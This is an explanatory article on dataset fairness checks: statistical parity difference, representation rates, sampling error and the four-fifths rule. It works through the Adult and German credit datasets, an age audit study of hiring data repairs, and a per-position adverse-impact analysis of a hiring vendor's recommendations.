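# Statistical parity difference and representation rates as fairness checks on datasets

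## What the two checks compute and what each can see

A fairness check on a dataset compares groups of people within a set of records, usually before anyone trains a model on them. Machine-learning models reproduce the patterns in their training data, so a model trained on a bank's old loan files picks up the loan officers' habits, including the bad ones. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such rules for leaving the method undefined.

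Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares how often each group has the favourable outcome, and the representation rate compares how many records each group has. Both are simple enough to compute in a spreadsheet. They measure separate properties, so a dataset can do well on one and badly on the other, and some kinds of unfairness affect neither.

### Definitions

Each check compares groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. The label is the outcome recorded for each person, which a model will learn to predict. One value of the label counts as favourable. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which introduced IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, gives receiving a loan, being hired and not being arrested as examples. A group's base rate is the share of its records with the favourable label.

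Someone has to decide which label value counts as favourable, and the choice can seem counterintuitive. In one chest X-ray collection that Ceccon and colleagues use, the favourable label is the presence of disease, because a positive finding brings medical attention.

Write d for the disadvantaged group and a for the advantaged one, n_d and n_a for their numbers of records, and r_d and r_a for their base rates. Then:

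- Statistical parity difference = r_d − r_a. Zero is parity. A negative value means that the disadvantaged group has the favourable outcome less often.
- Statistical rate = the lower of the two base rates ÷ the higher. One is parity.
- Representation rate = the smaller of n_d and n_a ÷ the larger. One means equal numbers.
- Representation gap = n_d ÷ (n_d + n_a) − the group's share of a named reference population. Zero means a proportionate sample.

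The two ratios follow *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2020), which defines them for any number of groups. For instance, a dataset reaches a representation rate of 0.8 only if the ratio is at least 0.8 for every pair of groups, so it is enough to compare the smallest group with the largest.

Publications use different sign conventions for the statistical parity difference, which complicates comparison. In IBM's toolkit and *Fair Enough* (2021), a negative difference means that the privileged group has the advantage. Ceccon and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same advantage appears as a positive difference in their work.

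### Recorded labels and model predictions

SPD has the same name and formula whether it is computed on the labels recorded in a dataset, to check the data, or on a model's predictions, to check the model. IBM's toolkit has a separate class of metrics for each use. The class for data takes a single labelled dataset, while the class for models takes one dataset with the true labels and another with the predicted ones. Both classes include SPD.

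Most research uses the model version of SPD. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of methods for making classifiers fairer, counts 136 publications that use SPD on predictions. It counts only 6 that compare the labels in the dataset, which it lists under the name "mean difference". An SPD reported in a paper therefore probably describes a model unless the text says otherwise.

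The quantities also differ in the data they need:

| Quantity | Protected attribute | Recorded labels | Model predictions | Figures for an outside population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rate | yes | no | no | no |
| Representation gap | yes | no | no | yes |
| SPD or statistical rate on labels | yes | yes | no | no |
| SPD or statistical rate on predictions | yes | no | yes | no |

All four rows need the protected attribute, so an organisation that never recorded race cannot check for race. Leaving the column out does not stop a model from using the information, because other features, called proxies, can partly reveal it. Postcode is the usual example of a proxy for race.

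SPD on labels also needs a label for everyone, which is an obstacle in survival data, where follow-up often ends before the event of interest. It uses the recorded labels even if they are wrong. Suppose half the members of each group deserve the favourable label, but record keepers wrongly deny it to one in five of the deserving members of the disadvantaged group. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 50%, and SPD is −0.10, the same as it would be for a genuine difference of ten percentage points. Errors that fall more on one group than another are called label bias, and SPD cannot distinguish them from real differences.

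SPD on predictions can be computed without knowing which outcome each person deserved. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes this as its main practical advantage, because reliable records of deserved outcomes are scarce.

Their invented mortgage example also connects the two versions of SPD. A bank has 8,000 applications, 2,000 from younger workers and 6,000 from experienced ones. Of the younger group 10% repay on time, and of the experienced group 33%, so SPD on the labels is −0.23. Now let a model pass 70% of the people who will repay and 30% of those who will not, with the same error rates in both groups. It passes 34% of the younger applicants and 43% of the experienced ones, for an SPD of −0.09 on predictions. The general relation, which follows from their equations, is

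SPD on predictions = SPD on labels × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

where the true positive rate is the share of deserving people whom the model passes and the false positive rate is the share of undeserving people whom it passes. Here the bracket equals 0.4. The gap shrank by more than half without anyone having made the model fairer: it shrank because the model makes mistakes. A model can bring the gap to zero this way only if the bracket is zero, and then it is as likely to pass an undeserving applicant as a deserving one, like a lottery. With unequal base rates, then, a model that is better than a lottery has to give up either parity or equal error rates.

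### The Adult income records

The Adult dataset, which comes from US census records of 1994, is one of the most popular test cases in fairness research. The label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the version that Ceccon and colleagues tabulate, men make up 68% of the records. High incomes occur in 31.25% of the men's records and 11.36% of the women's. So:

- SPD = 0.1136 − 0.3125 = −0.199
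- Statistical rate = 0.1136 ÷ 0.3125 = 0.36
- Representation rate = 0.32 ÷ 0.68 = 0.47

Per 10,000 records, that is 6,800 men, of whom 2,125 have high incomes, and 3,200 women, of whom about 364 do.

Copying every woman's record once adds no new information about women, but it brings the file to 6,400 women and 6,800 men and raises the representation rate to 0.94. The number of high earners among the women also doubles, from 364 to 727, so their base rate is still 11.36% and SPD is still −0.199.

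Changing the labels of about 636 women in the original file from low income to high gives 1,000 high earners among 3,200 women, or 31.25%, the same rate as for the men. This makes SPD zero but leaves the representation rate at 0.47, because no records were added or removed. Methods that reweight records can likewise change either number.

The checks are as independent in real data as in this exercise. The values below were calculated for several of the benchmark datasets that Ceccon and colleagues describe.

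| Dataset and favourable label | Groups compared | Representation rate | SPD on labels | Statistical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | women, men | 0.47 | −0.199 | 0.36 |
| Adult, high income | unmarried or divorced, married | 0.92 | −0.378 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, employed | other ethnicities, white | 0.12 | −0.064 | 0.89 |
| German credit, good credit risk | 25 or younger, older than 25 | 0.23 | −0.150 | 0.79 |
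| NIH chest X-rays, disease present | women, men | 0.85 | −0.013 | 0.97 |

The two Adult rows describe the same people. When Adult is split by marital status, the groups are close to equal in size, but the SPD is the largest in the table. Folktables, a set of employment records, has the most unequal group sizes but one of the smaller SPDs. Representation rate is therefore a very poor substitute for SPD when ranking these datasets.

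Small choices in cleaning the data also change the figures. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the full Adult file, a representation rate of 0.50. Many researchers first drop the 3,620 records with missing values, which probably explains the 0.47 figure.

Merging groups affects the representation rate more. Adult has five race categories, and studies usually merge four of them into "non-white". In the cleaned file this gives 6,319 non-white records and 38,903 white ones, a representation rate of 0.16. If the categories are kept separate, the smallest of the four can hold at most a quarter of those 6,319 records, so the rate cannot exceed about 0.04.

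### Which population is the reference

Whether a representation rate of 0.47 is a defect depends on what the dataset is for, which the rate doesn't take into account. If a group makes up 10% of a dataset and 10% of the population it is supposed to describe, the sample is proportionate and the representation gap is zero, yet the representation rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11. Adding records from the group until it makes up half the dataset raises the representation rate to a perfect 1, but also raises the gap to +0.40.

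Both figures are correct. An agency estimating a population average wants the gap near zero, or weights that correct for it. A hospital that wants a model to work for a rare group may deliberately collect data with a larger proportion of that group than the population has.

Ceccon and colleagues propose subtracting the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the advantaged group's, a measure similar to the representation rate. For men and women in Adult, the difference is 0.36. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that practitioners set the acceptable range based on a group's share of a target population. The threshold therefore still depends on a reference population that somebody has to choose.

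The choice of reference population is often disputable, and a representation gap means little if it is reported without one. For Adult, the gap is 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 if the reference is a population that is half women, but −0.08 if it is a workforce that is 40% women. For a bank's credit records, the reference could be everyone who applied, everyone who could have applied or every adult in the country, and the bank may know the composition of only the first.

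### Why proportionate selection is statistical parity

"Representation" is also used to describe differences in outcomes, which causes a good deal of confusion. Le Quy and colleagues write that women are "largely underrepresented in the high income group" of KDD Census-Income, a larger census file. Women are the majority of that file, with 148,109 records against 136,447 for men, a representation rate of 0.92. The phrase refers to the difference in the share with high incomes, about 10.0% of the men and 2.5% of the women, which gives an SPD of −0.075.

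The usage is legitimate. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), an early and influential treatment of fair classification, defines statistical parity in terms of composition: the people who receive a given decision have the same demographics as the whole population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to equal selection rates.

The proof is short. Let q_d and q_a be the shares of each group that a procedure selects. It selects q_d × n_d people from the disadvantaged group, out of q_d × n_d + q_a × n_a people in total. Proportionate representation among the selected means that

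q_d × n_d ÷ (q_d × n_d + q_a × n_a) = n_d ÷ (n_d + n_a).

Divide both sides by n_d and multiply out the denominators:

q_d × (n_d + n_a) = q_d × n_d + q_a × n_a.

Subtracting q_d × n_d from both sides leaves q_d × n_a = q_a × n_a, so q_d = q_a, which is statistical parity. Conversely, if both rates equal some q, q cancels from the top and bottom of the first fraction, leaving n_d ÷ (n_d + n_a). This holds whenever neither group is empty and the procedure selects someone.

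In the mortgage example, a model that selects 30% of each group picks 600 younger applicants and 1,800 experienced ones, so younger workers are 25% of those selected, matching their share of applicants. The same algebra applies to labels. Women are 32% of the Adult records but about 15% of the high earners in them, and the SPD of −0.199 measures the same disparity as a difference in rates.

The population in the proof, though, is the set of records that went into the procedure, which may not resemble any population outside it. If 40% of the people looking for a first home in the bank's region are younger workers, the applicant file has a representation gap of −0.15, and a perfectly proportionate selection from that file leaves the same gap in the mortgages. An auditor who reports that "representation is proportionate" may have checked only the selection against the file, or only the file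 against the outside population.

According to Bargh and colleagues, investigators of student grants in the Netherlands have used the composition test, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires it when organisations use profiling to pick people for closer investigation.

### How precise SPD is

A dataset is normally a sample, and an SPD from a sample is an estimate. Another batch of records from the same source would give a somewhat different figure. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove that the estimate follows a normal distribution around the true value once the groups are large enough. They state the result for predictions, but the algebra is the same for labels. Their variance formula simplifies to the familiar standard error for a difference between two proportions:

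standard error of SPD = √( r_d(1 − r_d) ÷ n_d + r_a(1 − r_a) ÷ n_a ).

The German credit dataset, 1,000 records of bank customers from the 1970s, shows what this means in practice. It has 190 people aged 25 or younger and 810 older ones. Of the younger group 57.9% have the label "good credit risk", and of the older group 72.8%, so SPD is −0.15. The terms under the root are

- for the younger group, 0.579 × 0.421 ÷ 190 = 0.00128
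- for the older group, 0.728 × 0.272 ÷ 810 = 0.00024

and the square root of their sum is 0.039, or about 0.04. A 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from −0.23 to −0.07. The younger customers almost certainly have a lower rate in the underlying population. Whether the gap is seven points or twenty-three, the data cannot settle.

The 190 younger customers contribute 84% of the variance, so adding thousands of older customers would hardly narrow the interval. With a tenth of the records and the same percentages, the standard error would be 0.12 and the interval would include zero. In the Adult dataset, which has more than 45,000 records, the standard error is about 0.004.

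The precision of SPD depends on the number of records in the smaller group, which the representation rate does not measure. A dataset with ten records from each of two groups has a representation rate of 1. A dataset of 100,000 records with 10,000 from the smaller group has a rate of only 0.11, but its SPD is far more precise.

Auditors make matters worse when they apply one fixed threshold to every group. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a set of records on US criminal defendants, using 20 random train-test splits, and audited groups defined by combinations of race, age and sex. A rule that flags any difference above 0.1 flagged one small group in about half the splits, while their own test gave the same result for that group in all 20. On the Adult dataset, they also found the opposite error, where the rule missed a large group whose gap was below the threshold but clearly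 not zero.

The normal approximation is unreliable for small groups. If either outcome has fewer than 30 people in either group, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a flat prior over the possible rates and updates it with the observed counts. They calculate that when a model rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to support a finding of disadvantage. When the model rejects 90% overall, a group of fewer than 35 cannot support that finding, even if every member is rejected.

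They propose replacing thresholds with significance tests, but in a dataset the size of Adult, a gap of one percentage point would be statistically significant, and few people would call that a serious disparity. A test helps decide whether a gap is distinguishable from zero, but deciding how large a gap is tolerable still requires a threshold and a reason for it. The standard error also measures only sampling variation, so it doesn't cover systematic errors such as label bias and skewed recruitment, which don't shrink as records accumulate.

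### Parity with the wrong people selected

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. The employer's model selects 40 from each group. All 40 selected from the advantaged group are qualified, but only 20 of the 40 selected from the disadvantaged group are.

Both groups have a selection rate of 40%, so SPD on predictions is zero. They also have equal base rates of qualification, so SPD on the labels is zero, and each has 100 records, so the representation rate is 1. These scores are all perfect, yet a qualified member of the advantaged group had an 80% chance of selection, compared with 40% for a qualified member of the disadvantaged group.

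The equal opportunity difference detects this. It is the gap between groups in the share of truly positive cases that a model identifies. Subtracting in the same order as for SPD gives 20 ÷ 50 − 40 ÷ 50 = −0.40. Computing it requires columns for the protected attribute, the prediction and the true label. True labels are often hard to obtain. An employer, for example, rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done. If the recorded labels are biased, the equal opportunity difference reflects that bias. It therefore can't simply replace SPD, which needs no true labels when applied to predictions.

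In 2011, Dwork and colleagues described a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which an organisation deliberately picks unqualified members of a protected group so that their later failures seem to justify excluding the group. They also reported a milder variant in hiring, in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates to satisfy the auditors but take less care to invite the best ones.

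An organisation can satisfy parity and still select unfairly without malice. In another of their examples, the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and those in the other go into finance. An organisation that doesn't know this and looks for talent by selecting for economics will pick the weaker students from the first culture while maintaining exact parity. They add that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for any part of it.

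The problem returns to the dataset when decisions become labels. If the employer records those 80 selections as "hired" and trains next year's model on the file, SPD on the new labels is zero, so the file would pass a check on those labels. But the disadvantaged group's records now include 20 unqualified people marked as successes and 30 qualified people marked as failures. The advantaged group's records include 10 false failures and no false successes.

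Dwork and colleagues object to treating parity as sufficient for fairness, but they credit it with neutralising proxies. A model that selects both groups at the same rate cannot use a proxy such as a postcode to exclude one of them.

### The four-fifths threshold

Exact parity almost never occurs, so users of these measures need a cut-off. The best-known cut-off comes from US employment law. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces it to California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. It became federal policy on 25 August 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice published the *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), enforcement agencies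 will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact". Celis and colleagues translate this into a statistical rate of 0.8 but note that the right value depends on the application.

The four-fifths rule requires a ratio of selection rates of at least 0.8, but Ferrara and colleagues describe it as a limit of 0.2 on the difference. This shortcut gives a very different result when selection rates are low. The Adult dataset's SPD of −0.199 would just pass a limit of 0.2, but its statistical rate is 0.36, less than half of what the four-fifths rule requires. When selection rates are high, the two limits nearly coincide. For example, rates of 99% and 78% narrowly fail both, with a difference of 0.21 and a ratio of 0.79.

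The ratio depends on which outcome one counts. In the German credit dataset, 27.2% of older customers and 42.1% of younger ones are labeled as bad credit. The statistical rate is 0.65 for bad credit and 0.79 for good credit. The difference is 15 points for either outcome, with the sign reversed.

German credit also shows that a sharp cut-off can give an unreliable result on a small sample. Of the 190 younger customers, 110 have the good label, which gives a statistical rate of 0.795, a failure. If just one more had the good label, the rate would be 0.802, a pass. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.70 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with both a clear violation and a comfortable pass.

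The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The following month OPM, the federal personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

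## Hiring data adjusted until callback rates were equal

An employer whose past decisions show a gap between groups can edit the records until the gap disappears and then train a model on the edited file. A common edit is to delete rejected members of the disadvantaged group until both groups have the same base rate, which brings SPD on the labels to zero. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, tested this edit on data from a hiring experiment about age. Models trained on the edited data looked fair, or slightly biased in favour of older people, when judged against employers' recorded decisions. After a correction for age discrimination in those decisions, the same test showed a bias in favour of younger people.

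### Measuring discrimination with invented applicants

In ordinary hiring records, a higher callback rate for younger applicants could mean either that employers prefer younger people or that the younger applicants were better qualified.

An audit study isolates the effect of a protected attribute on employers' responses. Researchers write fictitious applications, assign the attribute at random and send the applications to real employers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so any difference in responses beyond sampling error is an effect of the attribute. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), social scientists have run such studies since the 1950s, in recruitment, healthcare and social housing.

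The data come from an experiment that Neumark, Burn and Button published in 2019. They sent 40,208 résumés from invented applicants to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities and recorded which ones got callbacks. The jobs were in retail sales, administrative assistance, janitorial work and security. The applicants were aged 29–31, 49–51 or 64–66. Compared with the youngest group, the middle group's callback rate was 18% lower and the oldest group's was 35% lower.

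Sariola and colleagues merge the two upper age bands into one "older" group. Their table has 2,505 callbacks for 13,401 younger applicants (19%) and 3,587 for 25,532 older ones (14%). These rows sum to 38,933 résumés, although the printed total is 38,987. From the rows:

- SPD = 0.140 − 0.187 = −0.046
- Statistical rate = 0.140 ÷ 0.187 = 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold
- Representation rate = 13,401 ÷ 25,532 = 0.52

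The standard error of SPD is about 0.004, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Differences in qualifications are not a plausible explanation either, because the experimenters controlled them. SPD on the labels therefore estimates discrimination directly, which is rare for a dataset. The estimate depends on which résumés count as comparable, and that takes some judgment because a 65-year-old normally has a longer work history than a 30-year-old.

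### Deleting older rejections

The usual repair removes older applicants without callbacks, chosen at random, until the two rates match. With 3,587 older callbacks, that happens when the older group has N members, where

3,587 ÷ N = 2,505 ÷ 13,401, so N = 19,189.

Someone therefore has to delete 25,532 − 19,189 = 6,343 records, or 29% of the older rejections. SPD is then zero, and the representation rate rises from 0.52 to 13,401 ÷ 19,189 = 0.70. Both dataset checks improve. (This is an illustration on the full data. Sariola and colleagues deleted records only from the part of the data used for training.)

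The representation rate improves only because the disadvantaged group is the larger one. If older applicants had been a minority, the same deletions would have made it worse. The starting value of 0.52 also comes mostly from merging two of the three age bands, which can hide differences between them. The 18% and 35% figures imply that, after the deletions, the callback rate would be about 20% for the middle band and about 16% for the oldest, against 19% for the young. Applicants in their sixties would therefore still get fewer callbacks, even with an SPD of zero for "older" applicants as a whole.

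More importantly, deletion doesn't correct any callback decisions. Some of the people whose records were deleted missed a callback because of their age, but most wouldn't have gotten one at any age. The remaining records still label older people as failures when they were rejected only because of their age, and younger people as successes when they got a callback because of theirs, and a model can learn from both kinds of error.

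### Repairing labels one at a time

The alternative that Sariola and colleagues tested keeps every record and changes the labels that age most probably decided. It uses an estimate of the individual treatment effect, which here means how much being younger raises the chance of a callback for an applicant with a given set of features. Nobody can observe this effect, since each résumé went out with only one age on it. The procedure estimates it as follows:

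1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age and the other features.
2. Ask the forest for two predictions per applicant, one with the age set to "younger" and one with it set to "older", leaving everything else unchanged. If the predictions are 0.30 and 0.18, the estimated effect is 0.12.
3. Among younger applicants with a callback, find the one with the largest effect and change the label to "no callback".
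4. Among older applicants without a callback, find the one with the largest effect and change the label to "callback".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the callback rates are equal.

Step 4 follows the description in the text. The printed pseudocode instead picks the older applicant with the *smallest* effect. This looks like a mistake, but it is worth checking the code before reproducing the method.

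The stopping rule in step 5 relies on the audit design. Employers who ignored age would have called back both groups equally often, apart from chance, so equal rates are a reasonable target.

On the full data, the rates meet after 408 changes in each group, at 15.6%. The table compares the two repairs.

| | Original data | 6,343 older rejections deleted | 408 labels changed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
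| Younger: callbacks / applicants | 2,505 / 13,401 | 2,505 / 13,401 | 2,097 / 13,401 |
| Older: callbacks / applicants | 3,587 / 25,532 | 3,587 / 19,189 | 3,995 / 25,532 |
| SPD on labels | −0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation rate | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

If the 816 changed labels are the ones that were originally wrong, random deletion would remove only about 118 of the 408 wrong rejections and none of the 408 wrong callbacks. An auditor who saw only the last two rows would still prefer the deletions.

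### How the study judged the models

Sariola and colleagues trained two types of model, a random forest and a small neural network, to imitate the employers' decisions. The models' inputs included the applicant's age. The researchers trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times with a different fifth held out each time.

The researchers ranked the test applicants by each model's predicted chance of a callback and counted the top 16% as selected, matching the overall callback rate in the data. Without a fixed share, a model that selected more people would make more false positives for that reason alone.

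Their fairness measure is the false positive rate disparity, the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, with everyone whose test label is "no callback" counted as undeserving. A positive value means that the model is more lenient towards younger people. (The sign runs opposite to that of SPD, where a disadvantage for older applicants is negative.)

This measure depends heavily on the test labels, as an invented example in the study shows. Each age group has 100 people labeled as not deserving a callback, and a model selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, for a disparity of 0.10. But some of the labels are wrong. Another 20 younger people got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels gives the younger group 45 false positives out of 120. Among the 100 older people, 20 did deserve callbacks, and the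 model selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels leaves the older group with 5 false positives out of 80. The disparity is then 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.31, about three times as large, although the model selected the same people.

### What remained after the deletions

With no repair, the random forest had a disparity of 0.038 against older applicants. Training it on data with equalised callback rates seemed to overcorrect this, to −0.031. But when the researchers also repaired the test labels, the forest trained on equalised data had a disparity of 0.042, again against older applicants. The neural network's disparity was 0.095, which the study's abstract reports as "≈ 10% disparity" and which is a gap in false positive rates, not in callbacks.

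| Data | Model | Deletion, recorded test labels | Deletion, repaired test labels | Label repair in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random forest | −0.031 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Original | Neural network | – | 0.095 | – |
| Callback gap doubled | Random forest | −0.038 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| Spanish far more common among the young | Random forest | −0.08 | 0.145 | – |
| Spanish far more common among the young | Neural network | −0.11 | 0.27 | – |

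Dashes mark values that the study gives only in charts.

Repairing the training labels instead of deleting records cut the forest's disparity from 0.042 to 0.017, the study's advertised "up to 60%" reduction. It also lowered AUC by about one percentage point. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who got a callback above a randomly chosen person who did not.

To simulate greater discrimination by employers, the researchers randomly removed older applicants who had received callbacks until the gap reached ten percentage points, about twice the original. The forest trained on the remaining data still looked slightly biased towards older people when measured on the recorded labels, with a disparity of −0.038, but its disparity on repaired labels was 0.133. The greater discrimination increased the error in the fairness estimate from 0.073 to 0.171. Label repair kept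 the disparity to 0.049 and lowered AUC by about 2.1 points.

### When Spanish becomes a proxy for age

In real hiring data, unlike audit data, applicants from different groups also differ in ways that affect the outcome. Sariola and colleagues deliberately reintroduced this selection bias. In the experiment, speaking Spanish raised an applicant's chance of a callback and was, by design, equally common at every age. To make Spanish a proxy for age, they randomly dropped older Spanish speakers and younger non-speakers until, in the most extreme version, 90% of the younger applicants spoke Spanish and 10% of the older ones did.

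At that extreme, the neural network trained after deletion had a disparity of −0.11 on the recorded labels and 0.27 on the repaired ones. An auditor who had only the recorded labels would have concluded that the model discriminated against younger people and might have adjusted it to favour them further. Label repair gave the lowest disparity of the methods tested, as measured on repaired labels, but it too favoured younger people at the extreme.

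The stopping rule is also harder to defend in this experiment. When younger applicants are much more likely to have a skill that employers want, a fair employer would not necessarily call back younger and older applicants at equal rates.

### How far to trust the corrected labels

The case against deletion depends on test labels that are estimates. Audit data can show the size of the callback gap but not which applicants lost out, so the random forest estimates that. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for applicant quality and that the repair may introduce new biases through its choice of records. The comparison also favours their method, because the same procedure repaired the training labels and produced the test labels.

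The forest does not predict individual cases well. Without any repair, its AUC was 0.576 and the neural network's was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Both models were right about 78% of the time, while rejecting everyone would be right 84% of the time. Weak models can also distort fairness tests in the other direction. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) found that several AI résumé screeners looked relatively unbiased but failed to distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

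The shift is also larger than the published counts seem to explain. If the model had selected all 816 people with changed labels, the changes would raise the younger group's false positive rate by at most 408 ÷ 11,304 = 0.036 and lower the older group's by at most 408 ÷ 21,537 = 0.019. The total is 0.055, but the reported shift for the random forest is 0.073. Perhaps the repair changed more labels than equal rates require, or the two evaluations differed in some other way. A shift of 0.055 could still move the disparity from −0.031 to a positive value, but no higher than 0.024.

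A simpler test would have been to calculate SPD on the models' predictions. Because the résumés are comparable by design, this would show whether a model favours younger applicants, without corrected labels. The study instead reports false positive rates, which are ambiguous on their own. If a model selects equal shares of two equally qualified groups, a lower false positive rate in one group just means that the model picks more of that group's qualified members.

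This objection is weaker against the neural network's result than against the forest's. Suppose that 16% of each group is qualified and that the model selects equal shares of both groups. Each point of disparity in false positive rates must then be offset by 0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25 points in the share of qualified people selected. To offset the network's disparity of 0.095, qualified older applicants would need a 50-point advantage, which is implausible for such a weak model, so the network very probably did select younger people more often. Offsetting the forest's disparity of 0.042 would take a 22-point advantage, which is harder to rule out.

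The study also never evaluates an untreated model on repaired labels, so its results show that some disparity remained but not how much of the original discrimination the deletions removed.

These results come from one experiment on one protected attribute, in four kinds of mostly entry-level work, and the data end at the callback. The results might differ for race or sex, or in hiring for senior jobs. The researchers did not test other common repairs, such as reweighting the records.

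Few employers have audit data on their own decisions, so they usually can't tell how much of a callback gap is discrimination. Equalising the rates can do harm if the gap partly reflects a real difference in qualifications. *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) summarises related work in which the same audit data was altered so that one group really was better qualified. Popular fairness treatments then began to create discrimination.

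## Hiring recommendations that reach parity only when pooled

In the résumé experiment, random assignment sent applicants of every age to roughly the same mix of jobs. Real applicants choose where to apply, and groups often choose differently. Selection rates can also differ widely between jobs. When both are true, two groups can have the same overall selection rate even though one of them has a higher rate in every job.

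### Two jobs and one overall rate

Suppose a screening tool recommends applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants | White recommended | Black applicants | Black recommended | SPD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 40 (20%) | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| Job Y | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 320 (40%) | −0.20 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 0 | 1.00 |

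In the pooled file, SPD is 0 and the representation rate is 1, both perfect scores. Within each job, however, the tool recommends Black applicants at two-thirds of the White rate, which fails the four-fifths threshold.

The pooled rates match because most Black applicants applied for job Y, where the tool recommends a larger share of applicants from both groups. If the tool had recommended Black applicants at the White rate in each job, it would have recommended 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54% of them instead of 36%, a difference of 180 people.

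SPD can be split into two parts that show this. Let w_dj be the share of the disadvantaged group's applications that go to job j and r_dj the group's selection rate there, with w_aj and r_aj for the advantaged group. Then

SPD = Σ w_dj × (r_dj − r_aj) + Σ (w_dj − w_aj) × r_aj.

The first sum is the gap within jobs, and the second is the effect of applying to different jobs. In the example they are

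- within jobs: 0.2 × (−0.10) + 0.8 × (−0.20) = −0.18
- different jobs: (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.30 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.60 = +0.18

and SPD gives only their total.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every part of a dataset disappears or reverses in the combined data. A small change to the example would produce a reversal. If the tool recommended 45% of Black applicants for job Y instead of 40%, they would have the higher overall rate, 40% against 36%, but would still have the lower rate in both jobs.

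Pooling can also hide gaps in less paradoxical ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two gaps cancel. A large number of fair jobs can also dilute the gaps in a few very unfair ones.

### One vendor's recommendations at 156 employers

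Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for such gaps in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the results.

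Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from that of random people in pymetrics' database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the study, a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend". Employers usually reject the other applicants without anyone reviewing them. The recommendations are predictions, which become labels if an employer records them.

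Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The pooled SPD between Black and White applicants is therefore −0.058 and the ratio is 0.90, which is a comfortable pass but not exact parity. With roughly 155,000 Black and 640,000 White applications, the standard error is about 0.001, so chance cannot explain the gap. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis that also found nothing to prompt legal scrutiny.

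Bommasani and colleagues call a pooled analysis "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidelines, which apply the four-fifths rule job by job, so they tested each position separately. They count a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's recommendation rate for that position fails the four-fifths rule and the gap is statistically significant, with a z-score of at least 1.96.

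They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They also corrected for the number of tests, since hundreds of tests at the usual 5% level can produce dozens of false alarms. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the tests' m p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed arising by chance alone. The procedure finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ m, and accepts only the first k results. On average, at most about one in twenty accepted findings should then be false.

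| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

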